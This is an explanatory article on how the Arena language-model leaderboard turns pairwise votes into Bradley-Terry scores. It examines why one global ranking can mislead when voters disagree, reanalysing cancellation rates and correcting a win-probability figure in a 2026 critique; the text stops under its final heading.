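# Why a single Bradley-Terry ranking of language models can mislead when voters disagree

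## How do pairwise votes become one ranking of language models?

A language-model leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI chat systems from best to worst. Some leaderboards score models on exam-style questions with known answers. Others show people answers from two models, ask which is better, and compute a ranking from the votes. Arena is among the most widely cited vote-based leaderboards. It began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and was later called LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points (Arena, 2026).

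The points come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that gives each language model one score for all voters. In May 2026, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues argued in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that the global ranking, which is fitted to all votes together, hides groups of voters with conflicting preferences. Their argument depends on how a vote becomes a score.

### From a prompt to a recorded vote

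A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one looks better, then votes for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who set out the method in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over absolute marks because it is hard to hold many different people to one grading standard. The site reveals the models' names straight after the vote. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

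Arena excludes some votes from the fit. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since July 2025 Arena has capped the votes it counts on any heavily repeated prompt, which removes around 10% of all submissions. Arena also discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes), and since September 2025 it has dropped voters with statistically odd records. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since May it has counted votes from those battles too.

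A vote is decisive if it picks a winner. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. A "both bad" vote is harder to score because it records that both answers failed without ranking them, and analysts treat it in different ways. The Arena notebook code reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) groups it with ties. Moondra and colleagues leave it out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for one of Arena's public datasets, scores it as zero, the same as a loss.

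### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It attaches a number s(i) to each competitor i and sets the chance that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j))))

Equivalently, the odds of i beating j are e^(s(i) − s(j)). Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, which Arena has fixed by holding one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

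To estimate the scores, let w(i, j) be the number of votes in which i beat j, with each tie adding one half to w(i, j) and one half to w(j, i). The likelihood of the whole record is the product, over all ordered pairs, of

P(i beats j)^w(i, j)

and its logarithm is the sum of w(i, j) × log P(i beats j). Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the scores that make this sum as large as possible, which is to say the scores under which the votes people actually cast were most probable.

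Suppose there are only two models, and A wins 60 votes against B and loses 40. If p is the chance that A wins, the log-likelihood is 60 log p + 40 log(1 − p). It is highest where its slope is zero, at 60/p = 40/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6 and odds of 1.5. The score difference is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. On Arena's published scale, it is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. Adding twenty ties, each counted as half a win for each model, would make the record 70 to 50 and cut the lead to about 58 points.

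Bradley-Terry scores can always reproduce the record between two models exactly, but they may not be able to do so for three. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 60 to 40. The odds multiply, so the fitted odds that A beats C are 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. This is convenient for a leaderboard with hundreds of models, where most pairs have rarely been compared. But if people who did compare A and C preferred C, no set of three scores could reproduce all three results, and the fit would be a compromise. As models are added, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of scores. Fifty-two models form 1,326 pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model has only 51 free score differences to describe them. At the best fit, each model's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins, but the predicted and actual wins for any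 single pair can differ.

### What a gap in points means

Arena's points look like chess ratings because the site started with Elo, the chess rating system. Under Elo, a player's rating changes after every game by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Recent games therefore count more than old ones, which suits chess players because their strength changes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023) says the site switched to Bradley-Terry because it had the full history of votes and because most language models stay the same after release, so the order of the votes should not matter, though it notes that companies can alter a hosted model without notice.

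The familiar scale survived the switch. For a lead of d points, the chance of winning a vote is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in Elo points | Odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Arena's own material suggests that the base in this formula is 10, although statisticians usually write the Bradley-Terry model with e, as Chiang and colleagues do. The base matters because if Arena multiplied base-e scores by 400, a 400-point lead would mean odds of only 2.7 to 1. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (May 2023), describes the win probability as a logistic curve "with base 10". The notebook code written after the switch to Bradley-Terry sets the base to 10, the scale to 400 and the starting rating to 1,000. In a later post, Arena calls the last step, multiplying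 the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000, "purely cosmetic".

The size of the error bars is rough evidence that the newer code uses a base-10 scale. In the sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software package behind the boards, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a standard error of about 3.3 points. An error that small would require about 10,000 votes on a base-10 scale and 40,000 or more on a base-e scale. The average model in that dataset took part in about 5,000 votes.

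### Why some pairs meet more often

A vote between a strong model and a very weak one adds little information, since the result is nearly certain beforehand. Chiang and colleagues therefore described a sampling rule that picks each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it. This favours close contests and pairs with few votes. Arena's current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), instead typically gives public models equal chances of appearing and raises the chances of new and leading ones, partly for accuracy and partly to give visitors a better experience.

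Without a correction, the pairs Arena showed most often would have the most influence on the fit. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each vote in proportion to one divided by the probability of drawing its pair. If one pair comes up 1,000 times and another 100 times, each vote on the second pair gets ten times the weight, so the two pairs influence the scores equally. This weighting increases variance, because a few votes on a rare pair can now move the result. When Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, it reported wider confidence intervals and more ties in rank.

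If the Bradley-Terry formula described the votes perfectly, the weights would affect only the precision of the scores. When it doesn't, the scores are a compromise among the pairs, and the weights also affect what the scores measure because they change that compromise. Arena says in its policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it sets. This is true only if the goal is the best fit with every pair counted equally, and only if every pair has some chance of being matched. Retired models fail the second condition because they can't be matched with new ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical audit of Arena, found that models had disappeared from the site without notice to their developers and that such removals made the rankings less reliable.

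### What the confidence intervals cover

Each published score comes with a confidence interval. Arena used to compute these intervals by bootstrapping, or refitting the scores to many random resamples of the votes. Since July 2025 it has used a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. The intervals show only how far the scores might move if Arena collected another batch of votes of the same size from the same mix of people and prompts. Chiang and colleagues point out that their intervals, which use a "sandwich" estimate of the variance, stay valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. In that case, they are intervals for the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, which may still describe a particular voter poorly.

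Arena also uses the intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. For the best rank, it counts the models whose entire interval is above the model's own and adds one. For the worst, it counts the other models whose upper limit is above the model's lower limit and adds one. In the Arena-Rank sample output, Grok 4 is third with 1,093 points and a 95% interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1,118 to 1,131, has an interval entirely above Grok 4's. Seven of the nine other models listed, including Gemini, have upper limits above 1,078, so Grok 4's rank among the ten could be anywhere from second to eighth.

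None of these calculations uses information about who voted. In the first formula, s(i) has a label for the language model but none for the voter. A programmer in Berlin and a novelist in Jakarta therefore contribute to the same s(i), and the fit treats any difference between them as chance, even though a shared set of scores can fail when people want different things. Arena also includes terms that adjust for the style of an answer. In May 2026 it added terms that correct for a bias towards the left-hand model in converted chats and for the advantage a model gets when the earlier conversation came from the same company. Each of these terms also has a single coefficient for all voters.

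### The Arena 140k dataset

Most of the evidence about disagreement among Arena's voters comes from one public release, the Arena 140k dataset. According to LMArena's accompanying post, it contains about 140,000 text conversations with votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025. Each row holds one vote: the two models, the outcome (one of the four described above), the full conversation, and counts of length and formatting. It also has a timestamp, a language and task tags, such as maths, creative writing, instruction following and code. The more recent votes span over 100 languages, and slightly more than half are in English.

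A language model assigns the task tags, so they depend on the classifier as well as on the prompt. LMArena saw the share of prompts tagged "instruction following" drop sharply, and traced most of the drop to having replaced its classifier, Llama 3 70B, with a stricter one, DeepSeek V3.

The dataset doesn't identify voters, which Moondra and colleagues list as a limitation of their study, but it does include a session identifier. After voting, a user can continue the conversation with a newly drawn pair of models. The votes in that conversation share a session identifier and are numbered in order. LMArena assumes that a session generally belongs to one person. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, and the longest session has 118 votes. An analyst can therefore link some votes by the same person within a conversation, but not across separate visits.

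Those linked votes are poor repeat measurements because the models change each time and both newcomers receive the previous winner's answer as context, which can favor some models over others. Gemini models did worse in later votes than in first ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop was much smaller when the preceding answer had also come from a Gemini model.

Moondra and colleagues based their global ranking on 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They applied inverse-probability weights as Chiang and colleagues prescribe, and treated each vote as if it came from a separate user. Stanford AIMS Lab counts 128,287 votes and 53 models in the same release. Excluding "both bad" votes probably accounts for most of the difference. The models are now old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranks first in the Arena-Rank fit to these data, ranked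 95th on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

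## What does one ranking measure when voters disagree?

Two groups of voters can each follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly even though their combined votes don't follow any Bradley-Terry model. A single ranking fitted to the combined votes is then a compromise between the groups, and under fairly mild conditions a short calculation can identify that compromise.

### Why two Bradley-Terry groups do not add up to one

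Suppose 60% of voters prefer model a to model b, and b to c, each at odds of 9 to 1. The other 40% hold the reverse preferences at the same odds. Within each group the odds multiply as the formula requires, so the larger group prefers a to c at 81 to 1. Pooling the votes gives these shares:

| Pair | Larger group | Smaller group | All votes | Best single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 90% | 10% | 58% | 56% |
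| b over c | 90% | 10% | 58% | 56% |
| a over c | 98.8% | 1.2% | 59.8% | 62% |

If one Bradley-Terry model described all the voters, two shares of 58% would imply odds of (58/42)², or 1.91 to 1, for a over c, which is a share of about 66%. The actual share is about 60%. The two differ because the model adds log-odds (the logarithms of the odds), while pooling averages probabilities. The larger group casts only 60% of the votes, so in this example the pooled share can't rise above 60%, however strongly that group prefers a to c.

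*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model generally cannot represent a mixture of several such models. There are coincidental exceptions, such as when two groups of equal size have exactly opposite tastes. Votes on every pair then split 50–50, and equal scores for all models fit them perfectly, even though every voter has strong preferences.

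A set of scores can reproduce a table of vote shares if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed chain of models (Xing, 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*). In the example, the sum from a to b to c and back to a is 0.32 + 0.32 − 0.40, or about 0.25.

Xing applied this test to an older Arena release, keeping 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could reproduce about 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. In 2,000 datasets simulated from a single Bradley-Terry model, chance alone produced an average of 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the datasets had a figure as high as the real one. The misfit is therefore probably real, but it is small. After a rough correction for chance, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin flip. When Xing counted ties as half-wins, as Arena does, the evidence for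 a misfit was only borderline. Xing notes that the misfit could come from pooling different people and prompts, or from voters examining some comparisons more carefully than others.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger test, using 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. It compared each pair's direct record with the record implied by their results against shared opponents. On average, the two agreed almost exactly for models from different companies, but not for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues think near-copies are easier to tell apart because they differ in only a few details, though they say that disagreement among voters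 could contribute and that Arena's data can't separate the two causes. Good agreement on average doesn't show that voters want the same things either, since errors in opposite directions on different pairs can offset each other.

### The fitted order is the order of average win rates

Suppose every pair of models counts equally in the fit, so that the log-likelihood uses p(i, j), the share of votes on a pair in which i beats j, in place of the number of votes. If we raise s(i) slightly, the log-likelihood changes at a rate equal to the total, over all opponents j, of p(i, j) − P(i beats j). At the maximum the rate must be zero for every model, so

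Σ P(i beats j) = Σ p(i, j), summing over all opponents j

The right-hand side is model i's average win rate multiplied by its number of opponents. To compare models, imagine that each one also plays itself and wins half the time, which adds one half to both sides. The left-hand side is now F(s(i)), where

F(t) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − s(j)))), summing over all models j

F is the same function for every model and always increases with t, so a model with a higher average win rate than another must also have a higher score. This holds even if voters disagree and the Bradley-Terry formula is false. In the example above, the average win rates are about 59% for a, 50% for b and 41% for c, and the fit ranks the models in that order.

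Ranking by average win rate is an old voting method called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the link between Bradley-Terry and the Borda count into the study of AI training, where developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. These comparisons can depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects a comparison but that the reward model has no information about, such as who made it. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit orders the options by Borda count whatever the hidden context is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it decades before Bradley and Terry, though the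 early versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry formula held.

This result is the best defence of the global ranking. Even if voters disagree sharply, the ranking has a definite meaning: it orders models by how often a randomly chosen voter would prefer each one to a randomly chosen rival. That is a reasonable thing to know for anyone who must pick one model for a large and varied public. (On Arena the "average voter" is strictly the average vote, so people who vote often count for more.)

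The result applies to Arena only approximately, because its weights can't make up for pairs of models that have never been compared, such as a retired model and a newer one. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that when some pairs are missing, the two orders can differ even if the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. For example, a model that has been compared only with strong opponents may have a low win rate and still deserve a high score.

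An average win rate also doesn't measure how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two options, a and b, where half the voters value b at three points more than a and the other half value it at one point less. The vote splits 50–50, but b is better on average. If half the voters instead valued b at one point more and the other half at three points less, the vote would still split 50–50, but a would be better on average. No method that uses only the votes can distinguish these cases.

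For the same reason, the Borda count can favour an option that few people love. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups judging summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium ones. In their example, the medium summary wins about 50.3% of votes against either rival and comes first, although the long and short summaries both have a higher average value. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues call this the classic criticism of the Borda count, that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. They also note that a high Borda score tends to go to a compromise that no group strongly opposes, which is what people want in some settings.

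### A majority favourite can finish second

Suppose that 55% of voters rank three models a, b, c, from best to worst, and 45% rank them b, c, a. These voters never waver. Their votes give the following record:

| Model | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| b | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| c | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority of voters prefer a to each of its rivals, yet the Bradley-Terry fit ranks b first. It gives b a lead of about 92 Elo points over a, which implies that b should beat a in 63% of votes, but b wins only 45%. The lead comes entirely from comparisons with c, which every voter ranks below b but 45% of voters rank above a.

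If Arena removed c, only the votes between a and b would remain, and a would lead b by about 35 points. So removing the last-place model can change which model ranks first, even if no voter changes their mind. Adding a second copy of c would instead raise b's average win rate to 81.7% and leave a's at 55%.

Voters don't need to be this extreme. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a wins 60% of votes against each rival and b wins 90% against c. The average win rates are 60% for a and 65% for b, so b comes first again. However, a model that beats every rival by a majority can't finish last, because its average win rate is above 50% and the average over all models is exactly 50%.

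More votes would not fix these examples. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a company enters extra copies of a model and every voter follows the same Bradley-Terry formula. In that case, an extra competitor changes the others' results only by chance, and the change shrinks as votes accumulate. When voters disagree, the effect remains even with unlimited data. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equal groups, raising the third option's share of the sampled options from 2% to 4% is enough to swap the order of the other two.

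Arena's weights address the frequency problem, but not the choice of models on the leaderboard. If a company releases five similar versions of a model, each counts as a full opponent in every other model's average. Halpern and colleagues note that sensitivity to near-duplicates is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their preferences, has formal names for what went wrong here. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examined two requirements:

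- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers a to b, the final ranking must put a above b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it must be the final ranking.

In the 55–45 example, the fit violates pairwise majority consistency because it returns the order b, a, c even though a, b, c agrees with the majority on all three pairs.

Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting can fail both requirements when scores are linear, meaning that each option's score is a weighted sum of its known features. This can happen even when every pair is compared equally often. The result also applies to a broad family of methods that choose scores by minimising a convex penalty for disagreeing with voters, so switching to another of them would not help. In a linear model, options that share features can't be scored independently, so a compromise over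 some options can put others in an order that no voter wanted.

This theorem is sometimes relevant to reward models, but applying it to leaderboards would overstate their problem. Arena gives each language model its own score, with no features tying the scores together, and Ge and colleagues point out that the Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality in that case. If each voter has a consistent ranking and everyone puts a above b, then anyone who prefers b to some other model also prefers a to it. So a does at least as well as b against every other model and beats b every time, which gives a the higher average. Majority consistency still fails, as the example shows. Some voting rules avoid that failure but have drawbacks, discussed in "Can one leaderboard represent groups that disagree?".

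### The answer depends on who votes

In the first example, the fitted order was a, b, c because the group with that order made up 60% of voters. If that group made up 40%, the fitted order would be c, b, a, even though the models and each group's opinions of them would be the same.

A model may need more or less than half of voters to rank it first in order to lead the overall ranking. In the 55–45 example, let x be the share of voters who rank a first. Then a's average win rate is x and b's is 1 − x/2, so a leads only if x is more than two thirds. If x is less than two thirds, b leads, even when a clear majority of voters rank a first.

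Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a single score implicitly fixes how much weight each kind of user and task gets. Arena's weights depend on who happens to visit the site, and that has changed. LMSYS reported that 77% of conversations were in English by January 2024. That share had fallen to just over half by mid-2025 in the Arena 140k dataset. If English speakers prefer different models from everyone else, that shift alone could reorder the leaderboard.

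Moondra and colleagues compare the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses when someone combines the groups. Suppose models a and b have each faced a third model, r, 1,000 times, but have never met each other:

| | English votes | Other votes | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against r | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |
| b against r | 600 of 800 (75%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |

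Model a does better than model b against a third model, r, both among English speakers and among other voters. Yet b has the better overall record against r, because most of its votes came from English speakers, who are more likely to prefer either model to r. A Bradley-Terry model fit to all the votes would rank b above a.

The comparison with Simpson's paradox is useful but imperfect. Moondra and colleagues are mainly concerned with preference reversals, where one group prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, so any single ranking must contradict at least one group. In Simpson's paradox, the groups agree, but the combined result contradicts them all.

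A model can lead another in every group of voters and still rank below it overall only if different models meet different mixes of voters. If every pair of models meets the same mix and counts equally, a model's overall average win rate is a weighted average of its average win rates in the groups, with the same weights for every model, so a model that leads another in every group also leads it overall. Arena picks pairs without regard to who is voting, which should keep the mixes similar for models on the site at the same time. Models from different periods may have faced quite different voters, and inverse-probability weights don't correct for this.

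### Two explanations of one vote share

Suppose model a wins 60% of its votes against model b. The voters might all be alike, each preferring a 60% of the time, perhaps depending on the prompt or on whether a model happened to answer well that day. The votes then vary only because of noise. Or 60% of voters might always prefer a and 40% always prefer b, so the votes vary only because of differences between voters (heterogeneity).

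If 1,000 randomly chosen people each vote once, a will get about 600 votes in either population, give or take about 15. Each vote is an independent 60–40 draw in both cases, so the vote count has the same distribution. But in the first population, a is slightly better for everyone, while in the second, about 400 of the 1,000 people would be better off with b every time, even though the leaderboard ranks a higher.

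Votes on more pairs can't settle whether voters disagree, because any table of vote shares could come from identical voters who each choose at random with those probabilities. The 58%, 58% and 60% in the first example could arise this way too. A poor Bradley-Terry fit therefore doesn't prove that voters disagree.

Voters can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model fits their pooled votes perfectly. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Bradley-Terry formula follows if people judge each option by a common score plus a random term from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. If each voter draws new random terms for every vote, the variation in votes is noise. But if each voter draws them once and keeps them, every voter has a fixed personal ranking, and many of these rankings conflict. The pooled votes still match the formula exactly.

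Even when voters are perfectly consistent, we can learn little from vote shares about whether the same people are in the minority on every pair. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, construct two populations that rank six models, a to f. In one, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in exactly the reverse order. In the other, ten equal groups each have a different ranking. Both populations split 60–40 on every pair in favour of the alphabetically earlier model, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives both the same ranking.

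If people try only the top three models, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, which is a, b or c. In the first population, 40% of people will find only their three least favourite models, while their favourite, f, is ranked last. To find out which kind of population cast the votes, an analyst would need several votes from the same person. The section "Can disagreement between people be told apart from noise?" discusses this kind of evidence.

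## How many votes cancel out, and what does that prove?

If one person votes for model a over model b and another votes for b over a, the two votes leave neither model ahead. Moondra and colleagues call such votes cancelled. They found that most decisive votes in the Arena 140k dataset cancel, and offer this as a reason to distrust the global ranking.

### Counting cancelled votes

For one pair of models, each vote for the less popular model offsets one vote for the more popular model. The number of cancelled votes is therefore twice the smaller count:

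cancellation = 2 × min(w(a, b), w(b, a)) / (w(a, b) + w(b, a))

If a wins 64 votes and b wins 36, 72 of the 100 votes cancel and a has 28 left over. The cancelled share is 100% for an even split and 0% for a unanimous vote. For a whole dataset, we add up the cancelled votes across all pairs and divide by the total number of decisive votes, so pairs with more votes count for more.

Moondra and colleagues report a cancellation rate of 72.28% in their paper's introduction, or about 64,500 of 89,193 decisive votes, but "nearly two-thirds" in the abstract. Only the 72.28% figure comes with a definition, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Ties can't account for it, because adding them to the total lowers the rate to 59%, and also counting each tie as cancelled raises it to 77%. The abstract may mistakenly give the share of votes won by the more popular model in each pair, which is about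 64% when the cancellation rate is 72%, but this is only a guess.

A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes, including the "cancelled" ones. A 64–36 result means odds of 1.78 to 1, a lead of 100 Elo points. Without the 72 cancelled votes, the record would be 28–0, and no finite lead would be large enough to fit it.

The order of two models can be clear even when most of the votes between them cancel. In the data Bakshi and colleagues studied, about 71% of the votes between Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B cancel, but the larger model's lead is about 26 times its standard error.

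### Identical voters would cancel about as often

If identical voters each pick the better model 64% of the time, about 72% of their votes will cancel. The rate is the same if 64% of voters always prefer one model and 36% always prefer the other. Cancellation depends only on vote shares, which can't distinguish these two populations, as the previous section explained. A high cancellation rate therefore shows that the contests are close, but not whether voters have different preferences.

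Social choice researchers have studied nearly the same quantity, the "agreement index", which averages |2p − 1| over all pairs of options, where p is one option's share of the vote. For a single pair, |2p − 1| is one minus the cancellation rate. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) discusses the index and compares two populations ranking three options. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank the options a, b, c and half c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so all votes cancel and the agreement index is zero, even though only the second population has two opposed camps.

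Asking people to choose the best of three options would reveal the difference. Each option would get a third of the votes in the first population, while a and c would get half each in the second. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that two common measures of division require at least this kind of three-way information, but Arena shows voters only two answers at a time.

We can also estimate what the cancellation rate would be if all voters shared the scores in the global ranking and their votes differed only by chance. Moondra and colleagues list 20 of their 52 global scores, which run from 1,144 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 867 for Magistral. If the other 32 fall smoothly in between, two randomly chosen models are about 80 points apart on average. The higher-scoring model should win about 61% of votes, counting each tie as half a win. Ties are 18% of the votes in the fit, and leaving them out raises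 that model's share to about 63%. This corresponds to a cancellation rate of about 73%, almost exactly what Moondra and colleagues found.

This rough calculation means that the cancellation rate adds almost nothing to what the scores already imply. Consistent with this, Bakshi and colleagues found that results on individual pairs in the same dataset varied only slightly more than chance would predict, with a ratio of 1.13 where chance alone would give 1. But the calculation doesn't show that voters agree, because the scores come from the same votes, and any disagreement among voters has already pulled the scores closer together.

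Two votes can cancel out even when both voters want accuracy, because one of them may choose the wrong answer by mistake. LMSYS asked graduate students to judge a sample of Arena battles again without seeing the models' names, and to check the facts with a search engine. Two of these experts agreed with each other on 90% of battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and on 79% of battles between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts agreed with the original voters on 73% to 83% of battles. LMSYS attributes the disagreements between experts mostly to prompts with no single correct answer, and the voters' lower agreement with the experts mostly to mistakes such as missing a factual error.

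Opposite votes on a pair of models also usually concern different prompts. Visitors write their own prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab notes that these almost never recur across pairs. One vote might be about a poem and the opposite vote about a database query, and the same person could cast both without contradicting themselves.

The mix of prompts can therefore change the cancellation rate. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on movie recommendations. If people voted the same way, about 7% of votes would cancel on the first topic and 93% on the second. The mix does change in practice, as LMArena (2025) reported a substantial rise in hard and coding prompts when it compared votes from its new interface with older ones.

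### Matchmaking and small samples

The cancellation rate also depends on which models Arena pairs up. Suppose half of all votes are on pairs that split 52–48, where 96% of votes cancel, and half are on pairs that split 80–20, where 40% cancel. The overall rate is 68%. If Arena shows the close pairs more often, so that they get three-quarters of the votes, the rate rises to 82% even though voters' preferences haven't changed.

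LMSYS favoured pairs of closely matched models in Arena's early years. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about the global ranking's cautious predictions, and correctly add that it doesn't explain why preferences vary between language groups. But the practice does affect the cancellation rate, which counts votes without the inverse-probability weights they use to fit the scores.

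It isn't clear how much matchmaking raised the rate in the 2025 votes. Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't mention favouring close pairs, and a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also no longer mentions extra battles for new and leading models. Giving every pair equal weight, as the agreement index does, would remove this effect.

Having few votes per pair lowers the rate. With one vote on a pair, nothing can cancel. With two votes on an evenly matched pair, both go the same way half the time, so on average only half the votes cancel. The table gives the expected rate for an even contest and for one where the favourite has a 64% chance of winning each vote.

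| Votes on the pair | Even contest | 64–36 contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 46% |
| 10 | 75% | 66% |
| 67 | 90% | 72% |
| Very many | 100% | 72% |

The dataset averages about 67 decisive votes per pair, so this effect probably lowers the overall rate by only a point or two. Coverage is uneven, though. Bakshi and colleagues found at least 30 non-tied votes for 981 of the 1,378 possible pairs among the release's 53 models.

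The effect is much larger within small groups of voters. Moondra and colleagues fit separate rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes. If 50 votes are spread evenly over 1,326 pairs, hardly any pair gets two votes, and fewer than 2% of the votes cancel. With 2,000 votes, only about 38% cancel. Both figures assume that every voter picks the favourite 64% of the time. A low cancellation rate among Hungarian votes, for example, would therefore not show that Hungarian speakers agree with one another more than other people do.

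### Comparing language groups with random groups

A fair test would compare each language or task group with random groups of the same size. For example, an analyst could calculate the cancellation rate among Polish votes, then draw many random sets of votes from the whole dataset, each with as many votes on each pair of models as the Polish set. If the Polish votes cancelled less than the votes in nearly all the random sets, they would agree with each other more than chance can explain.

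Even then, the Polish rate might be low only because contests in Polish are more one-sided. Some models may write poor Polish and lose to almost everything, while the better model in each pair is the same as in other languages. To find conflicting preferences, the analyst should add up the cancelled votes within all the groups and compare the total with the pooled figure. In both of these examples, model a wins 64 of 100 votes overall:

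| | English votes, a to b | Other votes, a to b | Cancelled within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 39 to 11 | 25 to 25 | 22 + 50 = 72 |
| Opposite favourites | 45 to 5 | 19 to 31 | 10 + 38 = 48 |

In the first example, English voters clearly prefer a and the others are evenly split, but dividing the votes into these two groups doesn't change the total number of cancelled votes. That total falls only when the groups have opposite favourites, because votes for b in the group where b leads no longer cancel votes for a in the other group. A drop is therefore a sign of preference reversals. Small groups will have some opposite favourites by chance, though, so the analyst would still need to divide the votes at random many times to see how far the total usually falls.

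No one appears to have published this comparison as of early December 2026. Moondra and colleagues compare language and task groups with random groups, but they compare the spread of the fitted scores and the predicted win probabilities (discussed in "Do votes within one language or task agree more?"). Khalaf and colleagues come closer in one respect, because they looked for preference reversals among 23 models in the Arena 140k dataset across prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, but they didn't measure cancellation.

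The data are public, so others could run the test, but they would have to combine many pairs of models to get a clear answer, because most pairs have few votes within one language. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge other models' answers, kept only single-turn battles with a decisive first vote and answers of moderate length, which left 65,636 battles. Only three pairs of models had 100 or more of these battles in English, the dataset's most common language.

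## Are the top models a coin flip apart?

The leading model has a modest edge over its rivals, but a larger one than Moondra and colleagues report. Their abstract calls the top 50 models in the global ranking "statistically indistinguishable" and puts the win probability between any two of them at 0.53 or less. That figure comes from using the wrong logarithm base. The gap they cite implies a probability of about 0.57, and Arena has more than enough votes to distinguish that from an even split. The order of many neighbouring models is still uncertain.

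### Where the 53% comes from

On 4 May 2026, according to Moondra and colleagues, 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's site. A conversion table in their appendix gives a 50-point leader a 53% chance of winning a vote and a 400-point leader a 73% chance. Those values follow from

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/400))

where d is the lead in points. Arena's scale uses 10 in place of e, which gives 57% for 50 points and 91% for 400. The main text of the same paper also says that 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%, so the appendix contradicts it.

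Changing the base multiplies every lead by 2.3 in log-odds. On Arena's scale, a model with a 53% chance of winning leads by only 21 points, which was roughly the gap between first and fifth place in November 2026.

### Checking the figure against the boards

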